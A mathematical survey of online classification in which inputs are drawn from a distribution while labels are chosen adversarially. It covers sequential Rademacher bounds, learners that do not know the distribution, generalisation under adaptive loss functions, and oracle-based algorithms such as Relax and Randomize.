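3. **Insert random signs.** The two pairs in a round have the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged and flips the sign of that round's term. One can therefore multiply the term by a random sign σ_t.
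4. **Separate the two sequences.** The supremum of a difference is at most the sum of two suprema. These have equal expectations by symmetry, which produces a factor of 2.

The result is

V_T ≤ 2 sup_p E sup_h Σ_t σ_t |h(x_t) − y_t|.

Step 3 needs some care when the data depend on the past, because exchanging the pairs in round 1 changes the history from which the adversary chooses its distribution for round 2. Rakhlin and colleagues let each sign decide which of the two pairs counts as the past from then on, so the data form a binary tree with one branch for each sequence of signs. They call the expectation in the bound the distribution-dependent sequential Rademacher complexity.

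If the data are i.i.d., every node of the tree holds a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the quantity reduces to the classical Rademacher complexity, not divided by T. In the hybrid game, the inputs are fresh draws, but the labels can still differ between branches.

### Removing the labels

Two lemmas deal with the labels. The first bounds the hybrid complexity by

E_(x_1,…,x_T) sup_y E_σ sup_h Σ_t σ_t |h(x_t) − y_t(σ_1, …, σ_(t−1))|.

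This expression averages over inputs drawn from D, as in the classical setting, but takes the worst case over labels. The supremum over y ranges over all label trees, in which the label in round t may depend on the earlier signs.

To prove it, we first replace the average over each label by the worst label. The distribution of the inputs is the same on every branch, so the second copy of the data drops out. Finally, we move the averages over the inputs to the front. This can only increase the expression, because the labels may now depend on all T inputs, including future ones. The adversary in the game can't see future inputs, but allowing this dependence does not weaken the final bound, because the next lemma removes the labels entirely.

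For labels that are 0 or 1, the removal takes one identity:

|h(x_t) − y_t| = y_t + (1 − 2y_t) h(x_t).

After multiplication by σ_t, the first term averages to zero and does not depend on h. In the second, 1 − 2y_t is either +1 or −1, and the earlier signs determine it before σ_t is drawn. So whichever label the adversary chooses, σ_t(1 − 2y_t) is a fair random sign, independent of the earlier ones.

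The contraction lemma extends this to other losses. Let φ(h(x), y) be a loss that changes by at most |a − b| when the prediction changes from a to b. The proof replaces σ_t φ(h(x_t), y_t) by σ_t h(x_t) one round at a time, starting with round T. When it reaches round t, let A(h) be the sum of the terms from all other rounds. Averaging over σ_t gives

½ sup_f [A(f) + φ(f(x_t), y_t)] + ½ sup_g [A(g) − φ(g(x_t), y_t)]

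≤ ½ sup_(f,g) [A(f) + A(g) + |f(x_t) − g(x_t)|].

Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged and flips the sign of f(x_t) − g(x_t), so the absolute value can be dropped without changing the supremum. The expression then splits back into two suprema, which together equal the average over σ_t of sup_h [A(h) + σ_t h(x_t)]. This average does not contain y_t. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L instead of 1, the bound is multiplied by L.

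This argument works backwards from the last round because A must not depend on σ_t. Labels from later rounds could depend on σ_t, but the argument has already removed them by the time it reaches round t. If the adversary chose the inputs, later inputs would also depend on σ_t, and the pairing of f with g would fail. For adversarial inputs, Rakhlin and colleagues therefore use a version of the lemma with an extra factor of order log^(3/2) T.

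With the labels gone, the expression that remains is T·rad_T(H), so the value of the hybrid game is at most 2T·rad_T(H).

### The lower bound from coin flips

Suppose that the adversary ignores everything and labels each input by a fair coin flip. Whatever the learner predicts, its expected loss is 1/2 per round, or T/2 in total. Write σ_t = 2y_t − 1, which is a random sign. The loss of a hypothesis h in round t is

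|h(x_t) − y_t| = 1/2 − σ_t h(x_t) + σ_t/2.

Summing over the rounds, subtracting the smallest total from T/2 and averaging gives an expected regret of

E sup_h Σ_t σ_t h(x_t) = T·rad_T(H),

since the terms σ_t/2 average to zero. Every learner has exactly this expected regret against coin flips, even if it knows D and all the inputs in advance. Together the two bounds give

T·rad_T(H) ≤ V_T ≤ 2T·rad_T(H).

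The coin-flip adversary is about as weak as an adversary can be. It is oblivious even in the strict sense, because it could flip all its coins before play begins, and its flips and the random inputs form i.i.d. pairs. An adversary that adapts to everything in the past can therefore force at most twice the regret that coin flips force.

The learner's options matter just as little. The upper bound holds for a learner that chooses its distribution over H before seeing x_t, and the lower bound holds even for one that sees x_t first and may predict anything, so these extra options can reduce the optimal regret by at most half.

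Labels still matter when a true threshold generates them, because the learner then faces only about 2 ln T uncertain rounds. But if the adversary is free to make the labels as uninformative as coin flips, the inputs alone determine the achievable regret, up to the factor of two.

For a class of VC dimension d, Okoroafor and colleagues cite a Rademacher complexity of order √(d/T), so the value is at most of order √(dT). EStochAd's bound, √(dT log T), is larger by a factor of order √(log T).

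### Thresholds under random and adversarial inputs

If the adversary chooses the inputs as well, the corresponding measure is the sequential Rademacher complexity. Without division by T, it is

sup over trees x of E_σ sup_h Σ_t σ_t h(x_t(σ_1, …, σ_(t−1))).

The supremum runs over all binary trees of inputs, so each input may depend on the earlier signs. With coin-flip labels, the regret is again at least this large, and Rakhlin and colleagues give an upper bound larger by a factor of order log^(3/2) T. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) used the same measure to show that the optimal regret for binary classes is of order √(T · Ldim), where Ldim is the Littlestone dimension. This removed the logarithm from Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound.

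Thresholds show how far apart the two complexities can be. Suppose first that the inputs are i.i.d. from a continuous distribution, so all T are distinct. A threshold predicts 1 on the largest k inputs, for some k from 0 to T, and 0 on the rest. Summing the signs from the largest input down gives a random walk with ±1 steps, and the best k is where the walk is highest. So T·rad_T(H) is this walk's expected maximum, which is close to √(2T/π). For T = 10,000 it is about 79, and the value of the hybrid game is between 79 and 159.

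If the inputs follow the bisection tree, with the signs as labels, some threshold predicts 1 exactly in the rounds with a positive sign. The sum therefore averages T/2 (5,000 for T = 10,000), which is the regret that coin-flip bisection forces. The optimal regret is no larger, because a learner that always predicts 1/2 loses T/2 in total.

| Optimal regret for thresholds, T = 10,000 | Coin-flip labels | Adversarial labels |
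|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. inputs from a continuous distribution | about 79 | between 79 and 159 |
| Adversarial inputs | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Changing who chooses the labels alters the regret by at most a factor of two, while changing who chooses the inputs alters it by a factor of at least 31.

### A strategy exists, but the proof does not supply a practical one

The minimax theorem shows that a good strategy for the learner exists, but does not give a convenient way to compute it. In principle, the learner could recover the strategy from the nested formula for V_T, but this would require solving a minimax problem over distributions on H in every round, where each solution depends on the best play in all later rounds.

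EStochAd is an explicit algorithm, but it is slow. Buzaglo and Hazan's oracle-efficient method has expected regret of order √(dT log(1 + T/d)) · log² T, which is larger than the 2011 bound by only logarithmic factors.

### Does the learner need to know D?

The 2011 upper bound also assumes that the learner knows D. This follows from the definition of the value, which treats the adversary's restrictions as rules of the game that the learner's strategy may depend on. EStochAd does not need to know D. Later work still commonly assumed that the learner knows the input process. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes this assumption as standard in work on smoothed adversaries, although ordinary statistical learning does without it.

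Rakhlin and colleagues modeled a blind learner by changing the order of the choices. The learner first fixes a complete strategy, a rule for turning past observations into predictions, and the adversary then chooses the distribution. The blind value is the smallest worst-case regret that any such strategy can guarantee. It is at least as large as the value with a known distribution, and the question is how much larger it is.

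For i.i.d. pairs, they proved that a learner who doesn't know the distribution can learn the same classes as one who does, where learning a class means that the average regret goes to zero for the worst distribution. The proof connects both online problems to batch learning, where the learner gets one i.i.d. sample and must output a single hypothesis.

- A good batch learner gives a good blind online learner. It only has to be rerun on the past data before each prediction, and if its error goes to zero as the sample grows, so does the average error over the rounds.
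- If batch learning fails, the Rademacher complexity does not go to zero for the worst input distribution, because it bounds the batch error up to a factor of 4. Coin-flip labels then force regret proportional to T even on a learner that knows the distribution.

Rakhlin and colleagues conjectured that the same equivalence holds in the hybrid setting. For binary classes, the work of Lazaric and Munos already implies it. If the VC dimension is finite, EStochAd succeeds without access to D. If it is infinite, then for every T the class shatters a set of far more than T² points. If D is uniform on that set, the T inputs are almost certainly distinct, so for any labeling of them, some hypothesis fits it. Labels chosen by coin flips then force regret of about T/2, even if the learner has access to D.

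For real-valued hypotheses, the covers that Wu and colleagues constructed in 2022 give the missing half. The relevant measure is the fat-shattering dimension at scale α, which resembles the pseudo-dimension but requires hypotheses to lie at least α above or below each level. If this dimension is finite at every scale, a blind learner's regret is at most αT plus a term of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed α > 0. Since α can be arbitrarily small, the average regret goes to zero. If the dimension is infinite at some scale, batch learning fails, and so does hybrid learning with a known D. The conjecture is therefore true for absolute loss as a statement about which classes are learnable.

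In 2024, Wu and colleagues showed that a blind learner can match the known-distribution regret rate against oblivious adversaries up to powers of log T, including for real-valued classes. For binary classes and adaptive adversaries, EStochAd's regret bound is within a factor of order √(log T) of the known-distribution bound.

### Which logarithms are necessary

The 2022 covers introduced a further logarithm. For a binary class of VC dimension d, the logarithm of the cover's size was of order d log² T, so exponential weights on the cover had a regret bound of order √(dT) · log T, slightly worse than EStochAd's. Wu and Szpankowski (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features*, removed the extra factor. They constructed a distribution-blind cover whose log-size is at most

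7d(1 + ln T) + ln(1/δ) + ln 3,

where δ is the probability that the cover fails. Exponential weights on this cover gives regret of order √(dT log T), the same as EStochAd's. For d = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 1/T, the regret bound falls from about 1,610 to about 640.

Wu and Szpankowski also proved that exact covers cannot be much smaller in general. Their example is the class of functions on [0,1] that equal 1 on at most d points and 0 elsewhere. Under a continuous distribution, every set of at most d inputs gives a different label pattern, so the log of an exact cover's size is greater than d ln(T/d) for T ≥ 2d. A regret bound based only on the size of an exact cover therefore keeps a factor of √(log T).

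That limit applies to covers, and regret can be much smaller. In the same example, the best hypothesis can select at most d positive signs, so T·rad_T(H) is at most d and the optimal regret is at most 2d. A learner that always predicts 0 has regret at most d, even without knowing D, because its loss is the number of inputs labelled 1 and no hypothesis in the class can avoid more than d of those mistakes. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, its regret is at most 10, whereas the regret bound for exponential weights on even the smallest possible exact cover would be more than 580.

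The same difference appears for real-valued classes. Wu and Szpankowski found a class of pseudo-dimension 1 for which every blind cover of accuracy 1/T has log-size at least of order log² T, so the extra logarithm in the cover is unavoidable there. But the regression bound of Lazaric and Munos, whose covers need to be accurate only on average and not in every round, has just one logarithm inside the square root.

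For binary classes, the best of the blind bounds is larger than the 2011 bound for a known distribution by a factor of order √(log T). These results do not determine whether the extra factor is unavoidable for a blind learner.

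## From observed to expected losses when loss functions depend on past samples

In statistical learning, a hypothesis generalises if its average loss on the observed sample is close to its expected loss on a fresh input. This definition assumes that one loss function applies throughout. In the hybrid setting, the adversary commits to a new labelling function r_t in every round and may base it on x_1, …, x_(t−1), so each round has its own expected loss. For a hypothesis h, the generalisation gap is therefore

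(1/T) Σ_t ℓ(h(x_t), r_t(x_t)) − (1/T) Σ_t E_x[ℓ(h(x), r_t(x))].

The left-hand average uses the inputs that occurred. The other average keeps the functions r_1, …, r_T that the adversary chose but replaces each x_t with a fresh draw from D. Generalisation now means that the two averages are close for every h in H at once.

It matters that the definition uses the loss functions the adversary actually chose. Suppose D is uniform on [0,1], and from round 2 on the adversary labels every input 1 if x_1 ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis that always predicts 0 then has an average loss near 0 or near 1, each with probability 1/2, so however long the game lasts, this average never approaches its overall mean of about 1/2. But the gap is at most 1/T, because from round 2 on the observed loss equals the expected loss under that round's function.

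### Where the usual arguments stop

If r_t is the same function r in every round, the losses of a fixed hypothesis are i.i.d., and classical theory applies. But if r_t depends on earlier inputs, the losses can depend on each other, as in the example.

If the adversary must choose r_t from a small class, the i.i.d. theory can be applied to all functions ℓ(h(x), r(x)) with h in H and r in that class. This fails if the adversary's choices are unrestricted. For example, r_t could equal 1 on exactly the inputs seen so far and 0 everywhere else. The hypothesis that always predicts 0 would then have loss 1 on every past input, but expected loss 0 if D is continuous. The gap avoids this problem because it uses r_t only at x_t, which is drawn after the adversary has chosen r_t.

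For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, a martingale bound is enough. Let

Z_t(h) = ℓ(h(x_t), r_t(x_t)) − E_x[ℓ(h(x), r_t(x))].

Z_t(h) has mean zero conditional on everything that happened before x_t arrived. For losses between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality shows that the absolute gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2T)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is about 0.014 when T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

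A union bound extends this to N hypotheses by replacing 2/δ with 2N/δ. The bound becomes 0.023 for 1,000 hypotheses and 0.030 for a million, but it is useless for an infinite class. Keeping one hypothesis per label pattern on x_1, …, x_T doesn't solve the problem, because those hypotheses are chosen using the same inputs rather than in advance.

For binary classes, the grid argument of Lazaric and Munos avoids this problem. It builds a grid of hypotheses from an imaginary sample of T inputs that neither player sees. The grid is independent of the game, so the union bound applies to its members. Every other hypothesis rarely disagrees with its counterpart in the grid, so its gap is nearly the same. The gap is therefore of order √(d log(T/d)/T) for a class of VC dimension d.

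### A bound that does not depend on the adversary's functions

Okoroafor and colleagues prove a sharper bound, which also covers real-valued classes. Their Proposition 1.3 assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every h in H is then at most a constant times

L · rad_T(H) + L√(log(T/δ)/T).

The bound depends on the complexity of H but not on that of the functions r_t, which can be arbitrarily irregular. For a binary class with d = 10, T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the complexity term is about √(d/T) = 0.032 and the other term is about 0.035, ignoring constants.

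The proof reuses the symmetrisation and contraction steps from 2011, working backwards from round T. For binary predictions and labels, write g = 2h − 1 and s_t = 1 − 2r_t, which take only the values +1 and −1, so that the loss is ½ + ½ s_t(x)g(x). The adversary fixes s_T before x_T arrives, so symmetrisation can replace Z_T(h) with σ_T s_T(x_T)g(x_T), where σ_T is a random sign. As in the 2011 proof, σ_T s_T(x_T) is itself a fair random sign, so s_T disappears and only σ_T g(x_T) remains. Neither the input nor the sign in this term depends on the history, so the same steps can remove s_(T−1), and so on back to round 1. The result is

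E sup_h Σ_t Z_t(h) ≤ E sup_h Σ_t σ_t g(x_t) = 2T·rad_T(H).

This bounds the average size of the largest gap. To get a high-probability bound from such a result, one usually checks that changing one input changes the largest gap only slightly. That fails here, because changing x_1 can change every later function. For this step, Okoroafor and colleagues cite *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2013). But the symmetrisation lemma there takes the worst case over trees of inputs, which is too pessimistic for thresholds, so it has to be adapted to keep the inputs random.

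In the binary case, one can do this by applying the backward argument to exp(λ sup_h Σ_t Z_t(h)), with λ > 0, instead of to the supremum itself. Once the functions r_t are gone, only independent inputs and signs remain, and changing one input and its sign moves the supremum by at most 2. The usual method then works, and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap of every h is at most

2 rad_T(H) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/T)

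in absolute value. For thresholds with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.043.

If r_t is the same function in every round, this bound is the classical generalisation bound, apart from a constant. The classical proof can change one input at a time from the start, which halves the square-root term. The same argument covers i.i.d. pairs with random labels if we treat the label's randomness as part of the input.

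### Adaptive inputs break the bound

The backward argument relies on x_T having the same distribution whatever happened earlier. Rakhlin and colleagues proved in 2013 that when each input's distribution may depend on the past, the gap vanishes for every such process only if the sequential Rademacher complexity per round goes to zero. They give the example of thresholds, which satisfy the i.i.d. law but not this stronger one.

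Bisection shows how thresholds fail. Every label is 0, so a threshold's loss is its prediction. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the input is the midpoint of the remaining interval of thresholds or the point 0. The thresholds that predict 1 at the midpoint are kept if the midpoint appears, and those that predict 0 at the midpoint are kept otherwise.

Some threshold remains after all T rounds. It predicts 1 exactly when a midpoint appears, so its average observed loss is about 1/2. Its expected loss in each round with a midpoint is 1/2, because the input could equally well have been 0. In the other rounds its expected loss is 0. Its average expected loss is therefore about 1/4, and the gap between the two averages stays near 1/4 no matter how large T is.

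### The adversary must fix the function before the input arrives

If r_t could depend on x_t itself, the bound would fail even for a class with one hypothesis. Let D be continuous, let h always predict 0, and let r_t equal 1 at x_t and 0 everywhere else. The observed loss is 1 in every round and the expected loss is 0, so the gap is 1.

This still allows an adversary to label x_t after seeing it, since its plan for every possible input counts as a function fixed beforehand. If the adversary labels every input 1, then r_t equals 1 everywhere, the expected loss of h is also 1, and the gap is zero. The indicator of x_t agrees with the observed label, but not with the labels the adversary would have given to other inputs.

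The observed labels therefore don't determine the expected losses, so a learner that sees only y_t cannot calculate its expected-loss regret, even if it knows D. In the protocol of Okoroafor and colleagues, the learner sees the whole function r_t after each round. Their conversion between the two kinds of regret also works when the learner sees only labels, because only the analysis uses it, not the algorithm.

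### Converting one kind of regret into the other

Let R_T be the regret on the observed inputs and R̄_T the expected-loss regret. The conversion starts from the identity

R_T = A + R̄_T + C,

where A is the learner's total observed loss minus its total expected loss, and C is the smallest total expected loss in H minus the smallest total observed loss.

The learner and the adversary choose h_t and r_t without knowing x_t, so A is a single martingale, and bounding it doesn't require uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, A is at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

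C does require it, because the hypothesis with the smallest observed loss depends on the whole sample. The total expected loss of that hypothesis exceeds its total observed loss by at most T times the largest gap. The smallest total expected loss in H can only be lower, so C is also at most T times the largest gap. Starting instead from the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss gives the same bound on −C. The two kinds of regret therefore differ by at most order

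T·rad_T(H) + √(T log(T/δ))

when L = 1. For thresholds with T = 10,000, the explicit binary bound puts the difference below about 600 with probability 0.95. On average, R_T exceeds R̄_T by at most 2T·rad_T(H), or about 159. Since coin-flip labels already force regret of T·rad_T(H), bounding the expected-loss regret first costs little.

Okoroafor and colleagues describe expected-loss regret as the weaker benchmark, and this is true on average against an oblivious adversary. Against such an adversary, the hypothesis with the smallest total expected loss is fixed before the game, so its observed loss equals its expected loss on average. The best hypothesis on the observed inputs does at least as well, so the mean of R̄_T is at most the mean of R_T.

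An adaptive adversary can reverse this order. Let H contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and let D be uniform on [0,1]. For the first T/2 rounds, the label is 1 if x_t ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Both hypotheses have a total expected loss of T/4 over these rounds, but by chance one usually has a higher observed loss. In the remaining rounds, the adversary labels every input with the prediction of that worse hypothesis. It then has the smallest total loss, both observed and expected, but its observed loss exceeds its expected loss by about √(T/(4π)) on average. For T = 10,000, the mean of R̄_T is therefore about 28 higher than the mean of R_T, whatever the learner does.

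### Using hypotheses from the run as predictors

When the data are i.i.d. and the loss is fixed, a good online learner also provides a good predictor for fresh inputs. Littlestone's *From On-Line to Batch Learning* (1989) proposed running an online algorithm, then choosing whichever of its hypotheses does best in a separate testing phase. *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, showed that separate test data are unnecessary. By the martingale argument for A, the average expected loss of the learner's hypotheses is close to its average observed loss. A hypothesis from a randomly chosen round therefore has the same expected loss on average.

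If the loss is convex in the prediction, the average of the hypotheses does at least as well as this random choice. For other bounded losses, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues test each hypothesis on the data that arrived after the learner produced it. They choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum of average test loss and a penalty that is larger when fewer test data remain.

In the hybrid setting, let τ be a round chosen uniformly at random. The definition of expected-loss regret gives

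E_τ E_x[ℓ(h_τ(x), r_τ(x))] = min over h in H of (1/T) Σ_t E_x[ℓ(h(x), r_t(x))] + R̄_T/T.

Both h_τ and r_τ come from the same round. This makes no difference when the loss function is fixed, and the formula then gives the classical guarantee. When the functions change, a learner's hypotheses can do very well on the functions of their own rounds but badly on those of other rounds.

For example, suppose all labels are 1 for the first 4,000 rounds and 0 for the next 6,000. A learner that always repeats the previous label makes at most two mistakes, while the best constant prediction makes 4,000. But when the learner's hypothesis from a random round is tested against the label from another, independently chosen round, it is wrong about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the best constant prediction.

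Low regret also does not limit the chosen predictor's loss under r_(T+1), which may label every input the opposite way from that predictor. Similarly, Proposition 1.3 shows that the hypothesis with the smallest observed loss has nearly the smallest possible expected loss for r_1, …, r_T, but this guarantee does not extend to any later function.

The learner can have a guarantee against new functions if each past function was the worst one for its hypothesis in that round. Okoroafor and colleagues use this to find approximate equilibria of zero-sum games in which the learner's loss is E_x[u(h(x), r(x))], where u is convex in the learner's prediction and concave in the opponent's. In each round, the opponent chooses an approximate best reply r_t to h_t from a restricted class. By convexity, the average of the learner's hypotheses then does about as well against any function in that class as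 the hypotheses did, on average, against their best replies. The opponent computes r_t from the first t − 1 inputs, so x_t is a fresh draw. The opponent's class must also be small enough that a best reply on past inputs is nearly a best reply under D.

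## 2005 to 2016: optimisation oracles when inputs can be sampled in advance

EStochAd has nearly the best possible regret, but it is practical only when the VC dimension d is small, because it lists up to about T^d hypotheses and updates a weight for each one. An algorithm with an optimisation oracle does not need this list.

A learner that calls the oracle on the past data in each round and follows the hypothesis it returns can fail even if H contains only the two constant predictions. An adversary that knows this rule can label every input with the opposite of the learner's prediction. Over T rounds, the learner then makes T mistakes, while the better constant makes at most T/2. Random inputs do not help, because the adversary's strategy works for any inputs. The learner has to randomise, and it can do so by adding random examples to the dataset it gives the oracle.

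### Inputs known in advance

In 2005 Kakade and Kalai considered a learner that knows all T inputs, but not their labels, before round 1. They showed that an efficient algorithm for batch learning gives an efficient online algorithm in this setting, with expected regret of order T^(3/4) · √(d ln T). They left open whether such an algorithm could reach order √(dT), the rate for statistical learning. *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding* (Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir, 2011) showed that it could. For d = 1 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, this lowers the regret bound from about 3,000 to 100.

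In round t, their learner labels every later input by a coin flip. It then forms two datasets, each containing the past inputs with their true labels, the later inputs with their coin-flip labels, and x_t. The only difference is that x_t has label 0 in one dataset and label 1 in the other. Let M_0 and M_1 be the smallest numbers of mistakes that any hypothesis in H makes on the two datasets. The learner predicts

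p_t = (1 + M_0 − M_1)/2,

which is its probability of answering 1. For binary hypotheses, M_0 and M_1 are whole numbers that differ by at most 1, so p_t is 0, 1/2 or 1. The learner answers 1 if label 0 would cost the best hypothesis an extra mistake, answers 0 in the opposite case, and flips a coin if the two labels cost the same.

An older algorithm, the Minimax Forecaster, averages this prediction over all 2^(T−t) ways of labelling the later inputs. It has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but the average takes exponentially many oracle calls. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir proved that a single random labelling gives the same bound on expected regret. For the given inputs, this bound is the average of sup_h Σ_t σ_t h(x_t) over random signs σ_t. It is about 79 for thresholds on 10,000 distinct inputs, compared with the bound of 215 for exponential weights on the full grid.

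The learner needs to know only the set of future inputs, not their order, because the order does not affect M_0 or M_1. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir used this to predict the entries of an n × n matrix of ratings. The learner treats all n² positions as the known inputs, and the adversary chooses which one comes next. For matrices with bounded entries and trace norm (the sum of the singular values) of order n, the regret is of order n^(3/2), up to a smaller logarithmic term. The guarantee therefore becomes useful after about n^(3/2) entries, which for n = 1,000 is about 32,000 of the million entries, ignoring constants.

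For convex losses other than absolute loss, the learner converts each loss into a binary label using the randomised rounding of the paper's title. After predicting, it computes the slope of the loss at its prediction and draws an artificial label. The label is always 1 if the loss falls as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows, always the lower label if it rises that steeply, and a fair coin flip if the loss is flat. On average, regret on the artificial labels bounds the real regret, up to a scale factor.

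The artificial label now depends on the prediction, and therefore on the learner's own random draw. To limit this dependence, the algorithm averages its prediction in each round over a number of draws proportional to T. This requires on the order of T² oracle calls in total, and Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir do not claim that the method is practical.

### A potential built from imagined futures

If the inputs are i.i.d. and the learner can sample from D, it can make up the future inputs as well as their labels. *Relax and Randomize* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2012) gave a general method that covers this case. The method starts from the nested formula for the value of the game and replaces the part for future rounds with a simpler upper bound, called a relaxation. The relaxation acts as a potential, which assigns each position in the game a number that limits how much regret the learner can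 still end up with.

For absolute loss and binary labels, let L_t(h) be the total loss of h over the first t rounds, and define

Φ_t = E sup over h in H of [ Σ_(s>t) σ_s h(x̃_s) − L_t(h) ].

The x̃_s are simulated future inputs that the learner draws from D, the σ_s are random signs, and the expectation is over both. After the last round there are no future inputs to simulate, so Φ_T = −min_h L_T(h), and the regret equals the learner's total loss plus Φ_T.

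The potential must satisfy an inequality in every round:

E_(x_t) min over p of max over y of [ |p − y| + Φ_t ] ≤ Φ_(t−1).

In words, the learner must be able to choose p so that, whatever the label, its loss plus the new potential is on average at most the old potential. Checking this condition also produces the prediction rule.

1. Fix x_t, and let A_0 and A_1 be the values of Φ_t if the label is 0 or 1. The learner wants to minimise the larger of p + A_0 and 1 − p + A_1.
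2. The two are equal at p = (1 + A_1 − A_0)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 because changing one label changes each L_t(h) by at most 1. Their common value is (1 + A_0 + A_1)/2.
3. Let F(h) be the sum of the imagined terms minus L_(t−1)(h). Then A_0 = E sup_h [F(h) − h(x_t)] and A_1 = E sup_h [F(h) + h(x_t)] − 1.
4. Substituting these gives a common value of E sup_h [F(h) + σ_t h(x_t)], where σ_t is a new random sign. The two possible labels have become the two values of the sign.
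5. The real x_t comes from D, just like an imagined input. Averaging over x_t therefore gives exactly Φ_(t−1).

The inequality thus holds with equality. Applying it to round T, then to round T − 1 and so on back to round 1 shows that the expected regret is at most

Φ_0 = E sup_h Σ_s σ_s h(x̃_s) = T·rad_T(H).

The adversary may adapt to everything that has happened, because the inequality holds for both labels in every position. The bound is also the best possible, since coin-flip labels force regret of T·rad_T(H) on every learner. The 2011 analysis had an extra factor of 2 in its upper bound. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012) note in *Relax and Localize*, an extended version of the paper, that this factor is unnecessary for binary prediction with absolute loss. For thresholds and T = 10,000, the optimal regret of a learner that sees x_t before predicting is therefore about 79, the lower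 end of the earlier range of 79 to 159.

Only step 5 uses the distribution of the inputs, and it requires the imagined inputs to have the same distribution as the real ones. Wu and colleagues call this randomness matching. A learner without access to D cannot rely on it.

### One imagined future per round

The potential is an average over all imagined futures, which in general no learner could compute exactly, but a single random draw is enough. In each round the learner draws inputs x̃_(t+1), …, x̃_T and signs, then computes p as if this were the only possible future. The rule in step 2 is linear in A_0 and A_1, so the average of these predictions equals the prediction that uses the full potential. The absolute loss is also linear in p, since it is p if the label is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. The random prediction therefore has the same expected loss as the average prediction, whichever label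 the adversary picks.

For other convex losses the prediction is not linear in this way, but one draw is still enough. For each imagined future, the learner finds the prediction that is best against the worst label for that future. Because the adversary must choose one label without knowing the learner's draw, the learner's expected loss plus potential is at most the average of these separate worst cases. Rakhlin and colleagues show that this average satisfies the required inequality when the imagined terms have weight 2L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. For inputs known in advance, this removes the averaging from the 2011 algorithm. The learner solves two optimisation problems per round, and its expected regret is at most 2L times the Rademacher sum.

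Both arguments require the current draw to stay hidden until the adversary has fixed its label. When the inputs are known in advance, the learner could use the same coin flips in every round. Consecutive datasets would then differ at only one label, which may make the optimisation easier. But Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir's guarantee for reused flips bounds only the expected regret on a label sequence fixed in advance. With fresh flips in every round, the regret exceeds its bound by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is about 122 for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

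The identity that turns weights into labels for an ERM oracle also turns a random sign on an imagined input into a coin-flip label, so the learner can use ordinary ERM calls. The prediction is again (1 + M_0 − M_1)/2, with imagined inputs in place of the known ones. The learner makes two calls per round, whatever the VC dimension. It needs only the smallest number of mistakes from each call, so a value oracle is enough. For problems with κ possible labels, *Hierarchies of Relaxations for Online Prediction Problems with Evolving Constraints* (2015) describes a similar method that solves κ optimisation problems per round.

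Sampling adds to the computation. Round t requires T − t imagined inputs, so drawing new ones each round takes about 50 million samples from D over 10,000 rounds. Each oracle call must also process a dataset of T examples.

### One round with thresholds

Let D be uniform on [0,1], let H be the class of thresholds, and let the game last three rounds. In round 1 the input was 0.3 and its label was 1. In round 2 the input is 0.6. Every threshold that predicts 1 at 0.3 also predicts 1 at 0.6, so a learner that relied on the past label would predict 1.

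The learner draws one imagined input for round 3 and flips a coin for its label. A threshold can fit a dataset perfectly only if all inputs labelled 0 lie below all inputs labelled 1. If x_2 has label 0, no threshold fits perfectly, because 0.3 has label 1. The best threshold then makes exactly one mistake, whatever the imagined example is, so M_0 = 1. If x_2 has label 1, the minimum number of mistakes depends on the imagined example.

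| Imagined example | Probability | M_0 | M_1 | Prediction p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label 1, anywhere | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| label 0, below 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| label 0, above 0.3 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

For example, if the learner draws 0.8 with label 0, either prediction requires one mistake, so it flips a coin. Over all draws, its average prediction is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.825. It leans towards 1 but allows for the possibility that the always-0 hypothesis will catch up.

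The average prediction leaves the adversary indifferent between the two labels. If the label is 0, the learner's loss is 0.825 and the potential becomes −0.5. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.175 and the potential becomes 0.15. The loss and the new potential sum to 0.325 in both cases. The potential at the start of the game is the expected maximum of a three-step random walk, which is exactly 1, so the expected regret over the three rounds is at most 1.

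### An oracle is not enough when the losses are unrestricted

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, asked whether an oracle could make online learning efficient in general. In their model, a learner competes with N experts, and an adversary can choose the experts' losses freely in each round. The learner does not know the loss function in advance and can access it only through two oracles. One returns a given expert's loss for a given action of the adversary. The other takes any probability distribution over the adversary's actions and returns the expert with the smallest expected loss. Each call takes constant time.

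They proved that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee an expected average regret below 1/2 in total time better than order √N. This lower bound holds even against an oblivious adversary. In statistical learning, by contrast, an oracle allows learning from N hypotheses in time of order log N.

An oracle still helps somewhat. Exponential weights needs time of order N, while an algorithm by Hazan and Koren uses an oracle to bring average regret below ε in total time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. It uses the leader, the expert with the smallest total loss so far. If we rank the experts by the last round in which each one led, latest first, a random sample of about √N · log T experts very probably includes one of the top √N. The algorithm competes with that expert until the last round in which it leads. After that, at most √N experts lead, and a second routine keeps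 track of them.

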